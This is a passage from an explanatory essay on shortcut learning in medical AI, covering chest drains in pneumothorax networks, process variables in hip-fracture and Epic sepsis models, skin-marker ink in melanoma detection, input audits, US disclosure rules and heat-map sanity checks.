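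A buyer who sees the network's score of 0.90 expects it to help with patients who need a diagnosis, but most of that score comes from patients whose doctors have already found the problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe treated pneumothoraces as benign, though in their 2019 preprint they wrote "usually benign". The earlier wording seems better, since a drain can block or slip. Detecting a pneumothorax that persists despite a drain therefore has some value, but it is a different task from detecting an untreated one.

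A network that relies on drains to detect pneumothorax will miss patients at a hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment, and it may raise false alarms at a hospital that also uses drains for other purposes, such as removing fluid. It could also do harm if used to decide which X-rays are read first. At the Munich hospital studied in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), X-rays with a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. Software could move urgent images forward, but if it gives higher scores to images with drains, treated patients' X-rays will tend to be read before those of untreated patients.

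### Whether the drain explains the gap

Worse performance on patients without drains does not prove that a network looks for drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle, and that radiologists often miss them too. A network that ignored drains could still do worse on untreated patients.

The Munich study helps to separate these explanations because the researchers recorded the size of each pneumothorax. They tested several networks on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Of these patients, 677 had a pneumothorax on one side, and 507 of them had a tube. The sizes were almost the same in the two groups, with 40% of the pneumothoraces under 1 cm wide in patients with tubes and 41% in those without. One network nonetheless had an AUROC of 0.767 for cases with tubes and 0.601 for cases without, so size cannot explain much of that gap.

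The study also included 293 patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. The networks did worse when more of the comparison patients had tubes, as expected if a tube raises the score. In some subgroups, this effect could leave established networks trained only on public data unable to detect a pneumothorax. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* also reports that CheXNet detected pneumothoraces of every size poorly when the patients had no tubes, and notably better as the share with tubes rose.

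A replication on different data found a smaller gap. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CheXpert, a public Stanford dataset, and tested them on 600 of its images, half of them with pneumothorax. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the drains. The AUROC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax case had a drain, 0.77 when none did, and 0.81 when half did, so in this study the AUROC for the mixed set does equal the average of the other two. None of the images without pneumothorax showed a drain, so a network that detected only drains would have scored close to 1 on the set where every case had one. The AUROC of 0.85 suggests that these networks relied on drains only in part.

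When the researchers tested the same networks on NIH images, the gap widened from 0.08 to 0.16. On the Stanford images, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images only narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.08.

Chest drains can also make a network look biased between the sexes. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray networks detected pneumothorax less accurately in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* reports that men and women in the X-ray collections it studied have drains at different rates. When the researchers balanced the Stanford images for drains, the difference in accuracy between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. The paper concludes that drains cause a large part of the difference.

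### Newer networks and better labels

Rueckel and colleagues tried to make the network rely on the disease itself by training it to locate the pneumothorax as well as detect it. Radiologists and trained medical students outlined the collapsed area on the training images. An intermediate version, with outlines for 47% of its positive images, produced the gap of 0.767 to 0.601. The final version had outlines for all of them, and its AUROCs were 0.892 with tubes and 0.831 without. For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, tubes no longer had a statistically significant effect.

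The final version was also trained on images from more hospitals, including a small share from the Munich hospital that supplied the test images, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement. Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes X-ray equipment.

Commercial software may not depend on drains to detect pneumothorax. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial chest X-ray network on subgroups that included patients with and without drains. The network had an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous kind, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. They concluded that a comprehensively trained network can be resilient in several clinically important subgroups. The software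 company Harrison.ai has a commercial interest in the result and lists the study as evidence on its website, but the study is still evidence against the idea that every network trained on hospital X-rays will depend on drains.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) also found a small gap between images with and without chest drains. It trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and text. On NIH images, the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The overall AUROC, 0.839, is almost identical to the figure with drains. If both groups had the same comparison images, very few of the positive cases can have lacked a drain, and the 0.812 would be imprecise.

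| Test | All cases | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, NIH images | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, Stanford images | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Same networks, NIH images | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, intermediate version | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Final version | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, MedCLIP, NIH images | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

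The drain labels are uncertain. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) trained a network to find drains, used it to label the NIH images and closely reproduced Oakden-Rayner's result. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) built a drain detector for the Stanford images, but its AUROC was only 0.84 on 60 test images. The study kept only the images that the detector scored very high or very low. Wrong labels mix images with and without drains, which would usually make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

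Researchers still have to allow for treated patients in the public data. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that some images labeled positive in the NIH collection were taken after treatment, which affects how to interpret a model's sensitivity. The study therefore repeated its main result on a collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. The outlines confirm that the disease is visible, but not that it is untreated. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists chest tubes among the common causes of false alarms in pneumothorax detection software.

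### Hip fractures

Other traces of care are much harder to see than a chest drain. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined what a network could read from hip X-rays besides fractures, and whether it used that information to predict fractures. The study used 23,602 X-rays from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and 3% of the images showed a fracture.

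"Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables" used a network trained to recognise everyday objects to reduce each X-ray to a short list of numbers, then predicted 20 variables from those numbers. One was fracture, five described the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 described the hospital's process, such as which scanner staff had used and how long the patient had waited. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for scanner manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

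A model that used only hospital process variables, which record how staff handled the patient, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve the prediction, so the model got no useful information from the image beyond what those records already contained.

Badgeley and colleagues could not separate these traces of care from the bone in the pixels, so they changed the test patients instead. For each of the 207 fracture images in the test set, they chose the most similar image without a fracture. If a fracture patient had fallen and had a priority scan on a certain machine, they looked for a patient without a fracture for whom the same was true. Recognising the machine or the priority order then no longer helps a model identify fractures.

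| Images without fracture in the test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Random selection, as many as there were fractures | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 |

The confidence interval for the last figure is 0.46 to 0.58, so the network was not measurably better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it predicted fractures mainly through the associated variables. Performance dropped by about 0.09 after matching on patient variables (pain, falls and body mass index) and by another 0.15 after matching on hospital process variables. These shares depend on the order of matching, because the two sets of variables are correlated. For example, adding symptoms to the match on age and sex also made fractures about equally common on the two busiest machines.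 That is consistent with staff sending patients with different symptoms to different scanners, though the study did not test this directly.

The result describes the behavior of this one network, which the researchers built to compare many predictions quickly rather than to be accurate. It learned from only 572 fracture images. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 pixels square, which could erase a thin fracture line, and kept only ten summary numbers per image. A program inferred the fracture labels from radiologists' notes, and a fracture anywhere in the image counted. These limits may have made fractures hard for the network to detect, so that it relied more on shortcuts.

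Badgeley and colleagues ran the same check on a better network, developed by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The network had about twice as many training images and a fracture rate of 12%. It first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution, which also cut out the edges of the image. The check was less strict because the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on, but it still shows that a network can detect the fracture itself.

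At Mount Sinai, the network's 0.78 came partly from the judgement of staff who had already decided which patients needed an urgent scan. A radiologist who knows about that decision could count it twice. Suppose a patient has a 3% risk of fracture, and a recent fall triples the odds, which raises the risk to about 8%. If the network also triples the odds, but only because the image shows signs of how the hospital handles patients who have fallen, a radiologist who treats its score as new evidence would put the risk at 22%.

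The researchers simulated this with a formula that combined the network's score with the patient and process data as if they were independent. The formula's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that learned from all the data together. No radiologists took part. AUROC also measures only ranking, so the small loss would not fully reflect the kind of exaggerated risk in the example.

The study offers less evidence about what happens when scanning routines change. A network would lose one of its best clues at a hospital that sends every hip patient to the same scanner, and the clue might mislead it at a hospital with a different routine. It is reasonable to predict failure at other hospitals, but Badgeley and colleagues tested each network only on patients from its own institution.

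### Ink on skin lesions

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this ink affects a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was trained on more than 120,000 close-up images, and regulators had approved it as a medical device for the European market. The test was an experiment and did not follow patients in clinics.

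The researchers photographed 130 lesions, of which 107 were benign moles and 23 were melanomas. They photographed each lesion without ink and again with violet surgical marker, then cropped the marked images to remove the ink. The lesions were identical in every set, so differences between patients cannot explain the results. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Images | Benign moles flagged, of 107 | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | AUROC |
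|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms, and the share of flagged lesions that were melanomas fell from 56% to 28%. The AUROC fell by less than 0.05, to 0.922. Ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so their ranking changed little, but many benign moles crossed the threshold for an alert. A buyer who saw only the AUROC would think that the network handled inked images well.

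A clinic that marks every mole before photographing it would get far more false alarms than one that photographs first. A clinic that marks only some moles might do even worse, because the model could rank an inked benign mole above an unmarked melanoma. The study did not test this, because it evaluated marked and unmarked lesions separately.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images, which would have taught the network to associate the two. They didn't report how many training images had ink, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, and a test set came from the same clinics, the ink would raise the network's scores for melanomas that a dermatologist had already decided to remove. The experiment does not measure how much of the network's accuracy comes from those decisions.

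There were only 23 melanomas, so the difference between 22 and 23 detected means little. Cropped images led to 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for images that never had ink, so cropping must have helped in some way besides removing ink, perhaps by cutting out surrounding skin or making the lesion larger in the frame.

Skin images contain marks other than ink. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* describes rulers, coloured circles, gel bubbles and doctors' markings in the ISIC archive, a large public collection that many projects use for training. Whether a mark matters depends on the task. In *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, researchers trained a network to distinguish melanomas that had grown into the deeper skin from those confined to the surface layer, and kept the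 images with surgical markings. They reasoned that ink was probably less of a problem because every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal, but acknowledged that doctors might outline the thicker ones more often.

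## Would checking the inputs have caught the record-based models?

Unlike a chest drain in an X-ray, each input to a record-based model has a name, such as "heart rate" or "antibiotic order", so a hospital can check the inputs one at a time. The easiest check is to read the list of inputs and ask who creates each value and when. A hospital that has the fitted formula can also inspect how each input changes the prediction. The check that takes the most work is to measure performance again after removing an input, or after discarding every score produced after clinicians had begun to act.

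The Epic Sepsis Model matters most here because hospitals used it on patients. The Boston models of laboratory timing were research demonstrations, and the researchers had deliberately chosen test timing as an input, so nobody needed an audit to find the process features.

### Reading the list of inputs

Someone who knows the hospital's routines can check the list of inputs without patient data, using the input names and the definition of the label. For each input, the reviewer asks what prompts staff to create the value, and whether that usually happens before or after they suspect the disease.

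Epic released its sepsis model in 2017. Aquino (2019) reported in the pathologists' magazine CAP TODAY on a talk by T. Scott Isbell, director of clinical chemistry at Saint Louis University Hospital, which had begun using the model that year. Epic had examined 350 data elements to build the model, and Isbell went through the ones the model used. The first column of the table groups the inputs he described. The other two columns give the answers that ordinary hospital practice suggests, though a reader at another hospital might answer differently.

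| Input | What creates the value | On record before anyone suspects sepsis? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details, existing illnesses | Registration and earlier visits | Yes |
| Temperature, heart rate, breathing rate | Scheduled checks by nurses and monitors | Yes |
| Blood counts, creatinine | A doctor's order, often routine on admission | Often |
| Procalcitonin (a marker of bacterial infection), base excess (from a blood gas test) | A doctor's order, often prompted by a worry | Often not |
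| Intravenous lines, feeding tubes, airways | A decision to treat or monitor | Varies |
| "Various drugs" | A doctor's order | For antibiotics, usually not |

The last row should have concerned a careful reader, because clinicians usually order antibiotics after they suspect sepsis, and the model was supposed to anticipate that suspicion. Epic treated the clinician's intervention as the onset of sepsis, so how much this input could have helped the model in Epic's own tests depends on whether Epic counted scores from before or after the intervention. Customers therefore had good reason to ask which scores Epic had used.

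In Aquino's account, Isbell, a clinical chemist, mentioned the drugs without objecting to them. He complained that lactate was missing, calling the omission "glaringly obvious and remiss". High lactate is a sign of illness, but at Michigan a lactate measurement was the most common first order in patients who developed sepsis, so adding it would also have given the model another clue to what doctors suspected. An expert can read the whole list of inputs and still miss the process features if he is looking for something else.

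His list also helps to interpret the Michigan study, in which the model performed worse when the evaluation stopped at the lactate order. If the list was complete, the lactate result cannot have directly caused that drop. Either other inputs recorded at about the same time caused it, or the task was harder earlier in the stay.

### What Epic told its customers

Epic was open about using medications as inputs, and Bennett and colleagues had listed them in 2019. In Siwicki's interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey of Epic said that the company had studied hundreds of variables and settled on 50, including medication orders. Epic wrote in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that clinicians could hover over the score to see which parameters it used, and that details of the model's development were available to customers. The company told MedCity News that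 administrators could see the full formula. These public descriptions mention medications but not antibiotics specifically, although the display in the software may have been more specific.

Epic also gave customers a document for each model, which it calls a model brief. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared the briefs available in March 2021 for Epic's 12 most widely adopted models, including the sepsis model, with the items requested in 15 reporting guidelines.

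| Item | Briefs that reported it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Definition of the outcome | 12 |
| AUROC | 12 |
| External validation | 4 |
| Model coefficients, or a map of influential inputs | 1 |
| Statistics on missing data | 1 |
| Confidence intervals for performance | 0 |
| Enough information to replicate the model | 0 |

The reviewers gave briefs the benefit of the doubt, so these counts are generous. In their main results, Lu and colleagues do not identify which brief included coefficients. Epic's statement that administrators could see the formula may still be accurate, because the formula could be in the software but not in the brief. After discussions with the researchers, Epic added confidence intervals and more detail about missing data.

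Public criticism of the antibiotic input came in 2021. In July, the health news site STAT reported that employees of several large health systems were worried about the sepsis model and said it routinely failed to identify the condition in advance. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises that article. In September, STAT published Casey Ross's *Epic's sepsis algorithm is going off the rails in the real world*, which pointed to the model's use of antibiotic orders as a possible explanation for its poor performance. Kamran and colleagues later cited Ross's article when they argued that such a model may flag patients whom staff have already identified.

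Epic later moved away from antibiotic orders as a model input, which suggests that the criticism had some force. Corporate documents that STAT obtained in 2022 show that Epic recommended hospitals train the revised model on their own data before use. Epic also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying it started work in February 2021, four months before Wong and colleagues published their validation, so the revision was not simply a response to the bad press.

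A hospital that knows antibiotic orders are on the list still doesn't know how much the model's performance depends on them. Suppose that, by the time patients meet the criteria for sepsis, 50% of those with sepsis have an antibiotic order and 20% of the others do. Ranking patients by that column alone gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 2, or 0.65, by the formula used earlier to rank X-rays by hospital. If the evaluation counts only scores from before each patient's first antibiotic order, the column is "no" for everybody and its AUROC is 0.5. The input is the same in both calculations, so the hospital needs time-stamped data to tell which one describes the alerts that reach the ward.

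Isbell presented figures from an Epic report that gave a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40. These figures help a hospital choose a threshold, but they do not show how many of the correct alerts came before treatment.

### Inspecting the effect of each input

The best-known success of inspecting a model's fitted effects concerns pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

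Patients with asthma and pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they got extra treatment. If, for example, 5% of patients with asthma died and 11% of the others did, a model trained on these patients would learn that asthma cuts the odds of death by more than half. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had lowered their death rate. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could not be sure what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

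Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was accurate as well as readable. They fitted one to 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 inputs, in the form

log-odds of death = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve, learned from the data, that a doctor can view as a graph. The model was about as accurate as methods that people can't interpret, and it too had learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. Because asthma had its own term, the researchers could delete that term or let an expert redraw it without changing the rest of the model.

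Inspecting a model's effects shows the direction and size of each one. It requires either the fitted formula or software that shows each input's influence, and a clinician who can judge whether the effects make sense. It works well when an effect contradicts medical knowledge, as the asthma effect did.

The antibiotic input would probably have passed this inspection. Patients who receive antibiotics do have sepsis more often, so a positive weight would look right to a doctor. A weight of 1.2 would mean that an antibiotic order multiplies the predicted odds of sepsis by 3.3. A very large weight might have raised suspicion, but a clinician could also have taken it as a sign that the model had learned a real medical relationship.

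The method of fitting can also make a process feature look weaker than it is. Epic's model is a penalised regression, and one common penalty adds up the squares of the weights. Suppose two inputs almost always appear together, such as an antibiotic order and a new intravenous line. Giving one of them a weight of 1.2 adds 1.2² = 1.44 to the penalty, while giving each a weight of 0.6 adds only 0.72, so the fitting procedure splits the effect between them. Each weight then looks modest, although their combined effect is the same. A reader has to add up the weights of related inputs to see how much the model depends on doctors' decisions.

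Reading the list of inputs and inspecting their effects in the model catch different faults. Asthma is a long-standing diagnosis that staff know about on arrival, so reading the list would have given no reason to question it. The antibiotic order looks suspicious on the list, but its effect looks normal.

Both checks give less help with test timing, because neither can show why staff took a blood sample at 4 am.

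### Removing an input, or stopping at the first order

Ablation tests measure what process features contribute. Blanking an input shows how much a particular model relies on it. Retraining the model without the input lets related inputs take its place, so AUROC usually drops less, and the drop shows how much the input adds to the others.

By Epic's account, administrators had the formula for the first version, so a customer with a full history of the inputs could have blanked the antibiotic orders and recalculated the scores. Customers could not retrain the model, because Epic held the development data and sent every hospital the same weights. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train the second version on their own patients, so in principle they could retrain it without a given input. But it adds together many small decision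 trees, so no input has a single weight that a doctor can read. Its inputs still include procedures and the medications that staff give.

The other is the cut-off test, in which the model's AUROC at Michigan fell from 0.62 to 0.47. It can be run without the formula, using the time of each score, the time of each relevant order and a list of which patients developed sepsis.

Hospitals that ran the model had all three. At Michigan, the software had already produced the scores during normal operation, so the researchers "only had to pull the data", according to the University of Michigan. Bennett and colleagues used Colorado scores from June to October 2017, within months of the model's release, and compared their timing with the first lactate sample. The Michigan scores go back to October 2018, but the cut-off test based on them was published in February 2024.

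A hospital can run the cut-off test on past encounters before it switches on the alerts. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) reports that the Epic model scored 85,160 past encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals while the hospital system was deciding whether to use it for alerts. The paper uses these data to study alert thresholds and staff capacity rather than clinical recognition, but comparing the scores with the times of antibiotic and culture orders would allow a cut-off test. Using past encounters also avoids a problem with live data, where an alert may itself prompt the orders that set the cut-off.

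Before the release, only Epic and the three organisations that supplied the development data could have run the test. The data must have included intervention times, because Epic used them to date the onset of sepsis.

The test works with far fewer sepsis cases than Michigan's 3,766. When patients without sepsis greatly outnumber those with it and the AUROC is near 0.5, its standard error is about 1 ÷ √(12n), where n is the number of sepsis cases. For 3,766 cases this gives a 95% interval of about ±0.01, which matches the published interval of 0.46 to 0.48. For 100 cases it gives about ±0.06. A medium-sized hospital could therefore distinguish an AUROC of 0.62 from chance, but not much finer differences.

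Some checks for late alerts take less work. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes an analysis in which Burgin and colleagues compared alerts with antibiotic orders for 226 emergency patients. Many alerts came well after the order, and several patients with sepsis never triggered an alert. At Saint Louis, clinicians could respond to an alert by recording that appropriate treatment was already in place. Counting those responses would have given a rough measure of late alerts, although busy staff may not answer such prompts reliably.

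The cut-off test does not show which input is responsible. It also treats the first order as the start of suspicion, which is an imperfect measure because a doctor may discuss a patient with a colleague an hour before ordering anything, or may order a lactate test out of habit.

The test also doesn't measure whether an alert helps patients. Barey cites a trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland that randomised emergency patients to standard care or to care with the Epic warning displayed. She says patients with sepsis in the warning group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, and the hospital ended the trial early and turned the warnings on for everyone. She also credits the hospital's team of doctors and pharmacists. Trials that stop early tend to overstate benefits. Still, a model could fail a hospital's cut-off test while its alerts help by reminding staff to act.

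### When nearly every input is a process feature

The main objection to a feature audit is that it would flag almost everything. In the Boston study, whether a patient had a test at all was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. The Epic model receives blood counts, creatinine and procalcitonin because someone ordered them, and nurses check vital signs more often when they are worried. A strict auditor who removed every feature that reflects clinicians' decisions would keep little more than age, existing illnesses and routine vital signs.

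Some developers also include such inputs deliberately. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes Duke University's Sepsis Watch model. Its inputs include antibiotic administration and lactate measurement, because the team had found that indicators of clinical interventions improved performance. The paper adds that other researchers recommend this practice for models meant for clinical use.

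One reply is that the auditor should ask more narrowly whether the input will exist, with the same meaning, when somebody needs the prediction. A creatinine result from a routine admission test passes this check, but an antibiotic order fails it if the model is meant to warn a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis.

Whether an antibiotic record is an acceptable input depends on the model's purpose. Sepsis Watch was meant to leave clinicians time to confirm the diagnosis and complete a set of treatments that a federal quality measure requires. A doctor may have given the antibiotic but not yet ordered the blood culture or repeated the lactate test. For that purpose, the antibiotic record exists when staff need the prediction, so using it is reasonable. If a hospital presents the same model to staff as an early warning, the antibiotic record becomes label leakage.

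The question is hard to apply to yes-or-no inputs because they always have a value. For example, "antibiotic ordered" is set to "no" from admission. The "yes" that raises the score has to arrive in time, and whether it does varies between patients. Among Michigan's sepsis patients who had an antibiotic order, a quarter had it more than 11 hours before they met the criteria, and another quarter had it more than 54 minutes afterwards. Some of the early orders may have been for a different infection or to prevent one after surgery, in which case they were on record in time but weren't a response to sepsis.

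Even orders for the same test can mean different things. At Michigan, 38% of lactate orders came from an order set, a bundle of orders that a doctor selects in one step. A lactate order from a sepsis bundle probably reflects a stronger suspicion of sepsis than an individual order does, but a column that records only "lactate ordered" doesn't distinguish the two.

To answer the question properly, the auditor therefore has to count how many patients had the value on record before clinical recognition, which takes the same time-stamped data as a cut-off test. Reading the list of inputs can settle clear cases, such as an antibiotic order in an early-warning model, and show which other inputs to check this way.

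Asthma passes this check because it is on record when the patient arrives and the diagnosis means the same thing at every hospital. The model was still dangerous, because the link between asthma and survival depended on intensive care that patients might not have received if doctors had followed the prediction. An auditor also has to ask whether the link would still hold once doctors act on the model's predictions. Stored data cannot fully show this, because they reflect decisions that doctors made without the model.

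With these additions, the reply answers the objection for the Epic model. Checking the inputs would not have ruled out most of the 50, but it would have singled out antibiotic orders and put procalcitonin, blood gases and intravenous lines on a list for counting.

### Which hospitals test their models

Hospitals that have the data to check a model do not always do so. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 survey responses of 2,425 hospitals. They found that 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

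Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to test locally. So the hospitals least likely to test were the ones that relied most on the vendor's claims. The figures are also self-reported, and a hospital that "evaluated accuracy" may only have calculated an AUROC. At Michigan, an AUROC calculated from every score up to discharge was 0.87, which would have looked reassuring.

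Validation could miss the same problem in the second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems, along with low positive predictive values and a heavy alert burden. It recommends that each hospital run its own validation. Unless that validation analyzes scores from before the first order separately from those after it, it will not show whether the alerts give clinicians new information.

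Commercial arrangements may also discourage testing. STAT's July 2021 investigation reported that Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms. Some hospitals saw benefits after refining the sepsis model, but this took at least a year. Karandeep Singh of the Michigan team, quoted by Healthcare Innovation, argued that Epic's models deserve extra scrutiny because the company both makes models and controls the platform that other developers' models run on. He also credited Epic with letting outside developers run their models in its software.

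### The federal disclosure rule

US regulation has mainly covered what vendors must disclose. In January 2024 the federal office that certifies record software published a rule called HTI-1 (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). From the start of 2025, it requires makers of certified software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include its intended use, the patients in the training data, how the developer tested it on outside data, how well it performed and how often the developer updates it.

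The rule would have helped Epic's early customers, because only a third of the model briefs that Lu and colleagues examined described an external validation. It is weaker on process features, because its minimum requirements for inputs focus on whether the tool uses characteristics such as race, sex, age and social circumstances. They do not specifically require a developer to disclose that antibiotic orders are an input, publish the weights or report performance before clinical recognition. A developer could supply all 31 items for a model like Epic's first version without disclosing its main weakness.

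In December 2025 the same office proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would remove the 2024 disclosure requirements as part of a broad cut in certification requirements. The office took comments until February 2026, and the 2024 requirements bind software makers unless a final rule removes them. If that happens, hospitals would again depend on their contracts and the vendor's willingness to explain a model's inputs, as they did in 2017.

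## Would inspection have caught the image models?

A clinician can read through the 50 inputs of a record-based model in an afternoon. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained takes an X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, so it has 50,176 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these inputs also have no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show collarbone in one patient and air in the next. Reading the network's weights doesn't help either, because there are 6,963,081 of them. Zech and colleagues note that guidelines ask developers to name every feature and report its coefficient, and call this "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning".

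Auditors can instead map the image regions that raised the score, or they can change the images, the test patients or the training and measure how the scores change.

### How a heat map is computed

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, described the class activation map, which suits networks that average their final maps before weighting them. In such a network, the score is the weighted sum of the averages F of the final maps f(x, y):

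score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

The heat map uses the same weights but skips the averaging, so it has a value at every position:

heat(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Suppose a network has only two final maps, each with four cells. One responds to haze and is 4 in the lower right cell. The other responds to printed letters and is 8 in the upper left cell. All other cells are 0, so the maps average 1 and 2. If the weights are 1 for haze and 2 for letters, the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The heat map is 1 × 4 = 4 in the lower right cell, 2 × 8 = 16 in the upper left, and 0 elsewhere. Its four cells also average 5, and 80% of the score came from the upper left cell, where the letters are.

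A class activation map breaks the score down exactly by location, apart from any constant the network adds, but it doesn't show which features produced the score at each location. On a 224 × 224-pixel image with a 7 × 7 map, each cell covers a 32 × 32-pixel square, about 2% of the picture, which may contain a rib, a tube and diseased lung at once. Grad-CAM, a later method, extends the idea to other networks by estimating each feature map's weight from how much small changes in that map change the score.

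### What the maps revealed

Zech and colleagues made their maps for the network that identified the hospital. On average, the corners of the image contributed most. Most regions individually provided evidence for the correct hospital, so the metal side marker stood out only after they subtracted the evidence for the other hospitals and then the average of the remaining values.

These maps show which parts of an X-ray reveal the hospital it came from. They explain a different network from the pneumonia one, so they do not show what the pneumonia network relied on.

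Zech and colleagues found another clue without a map, but only when they looked through the images themselves. At Mount Sinai, where a network had separated ward from emergency department images without error, the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and carried distinctive text. Anyone who had opened a few images from each department beforehand would probably have noticed this too.

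Heat maps were more useful for the COVID-19 networks, because the researchers drew them for the disease networks themselves. Besides side markers and image borders, DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports a clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps from published COVID-19 networks. The maps often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in both lungs typical of the disease. All of these networks had AUROCs above 0.93 on the pooled public test set, but their performance dropped steeply on outside images, a problem the reviewers could have warned of from the public images alone.

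### Sanity checks

A heat map can look convincing without depending on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this:

- **Random weights.** Replace the trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraw the map. If it barely changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned.
- **Random labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that no real relation is left to learn, and train the network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they do not explain how images relate to labels.

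Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did simple gradient maps, which show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that produces crisp pictures, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A radiologist might find such an outline of the lungs reassuring, even though an untrained network would produce it too.

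Two other methods produced maps that still looked much like the originals after the researchers randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions had changed completely. The visual resemblance came from the shape of the object in the image, which did not depend on the network.

A map must at least pass these checks, but passing them shows only that the map depends on the network. Someone reading the map could still miss a shortcut.

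### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

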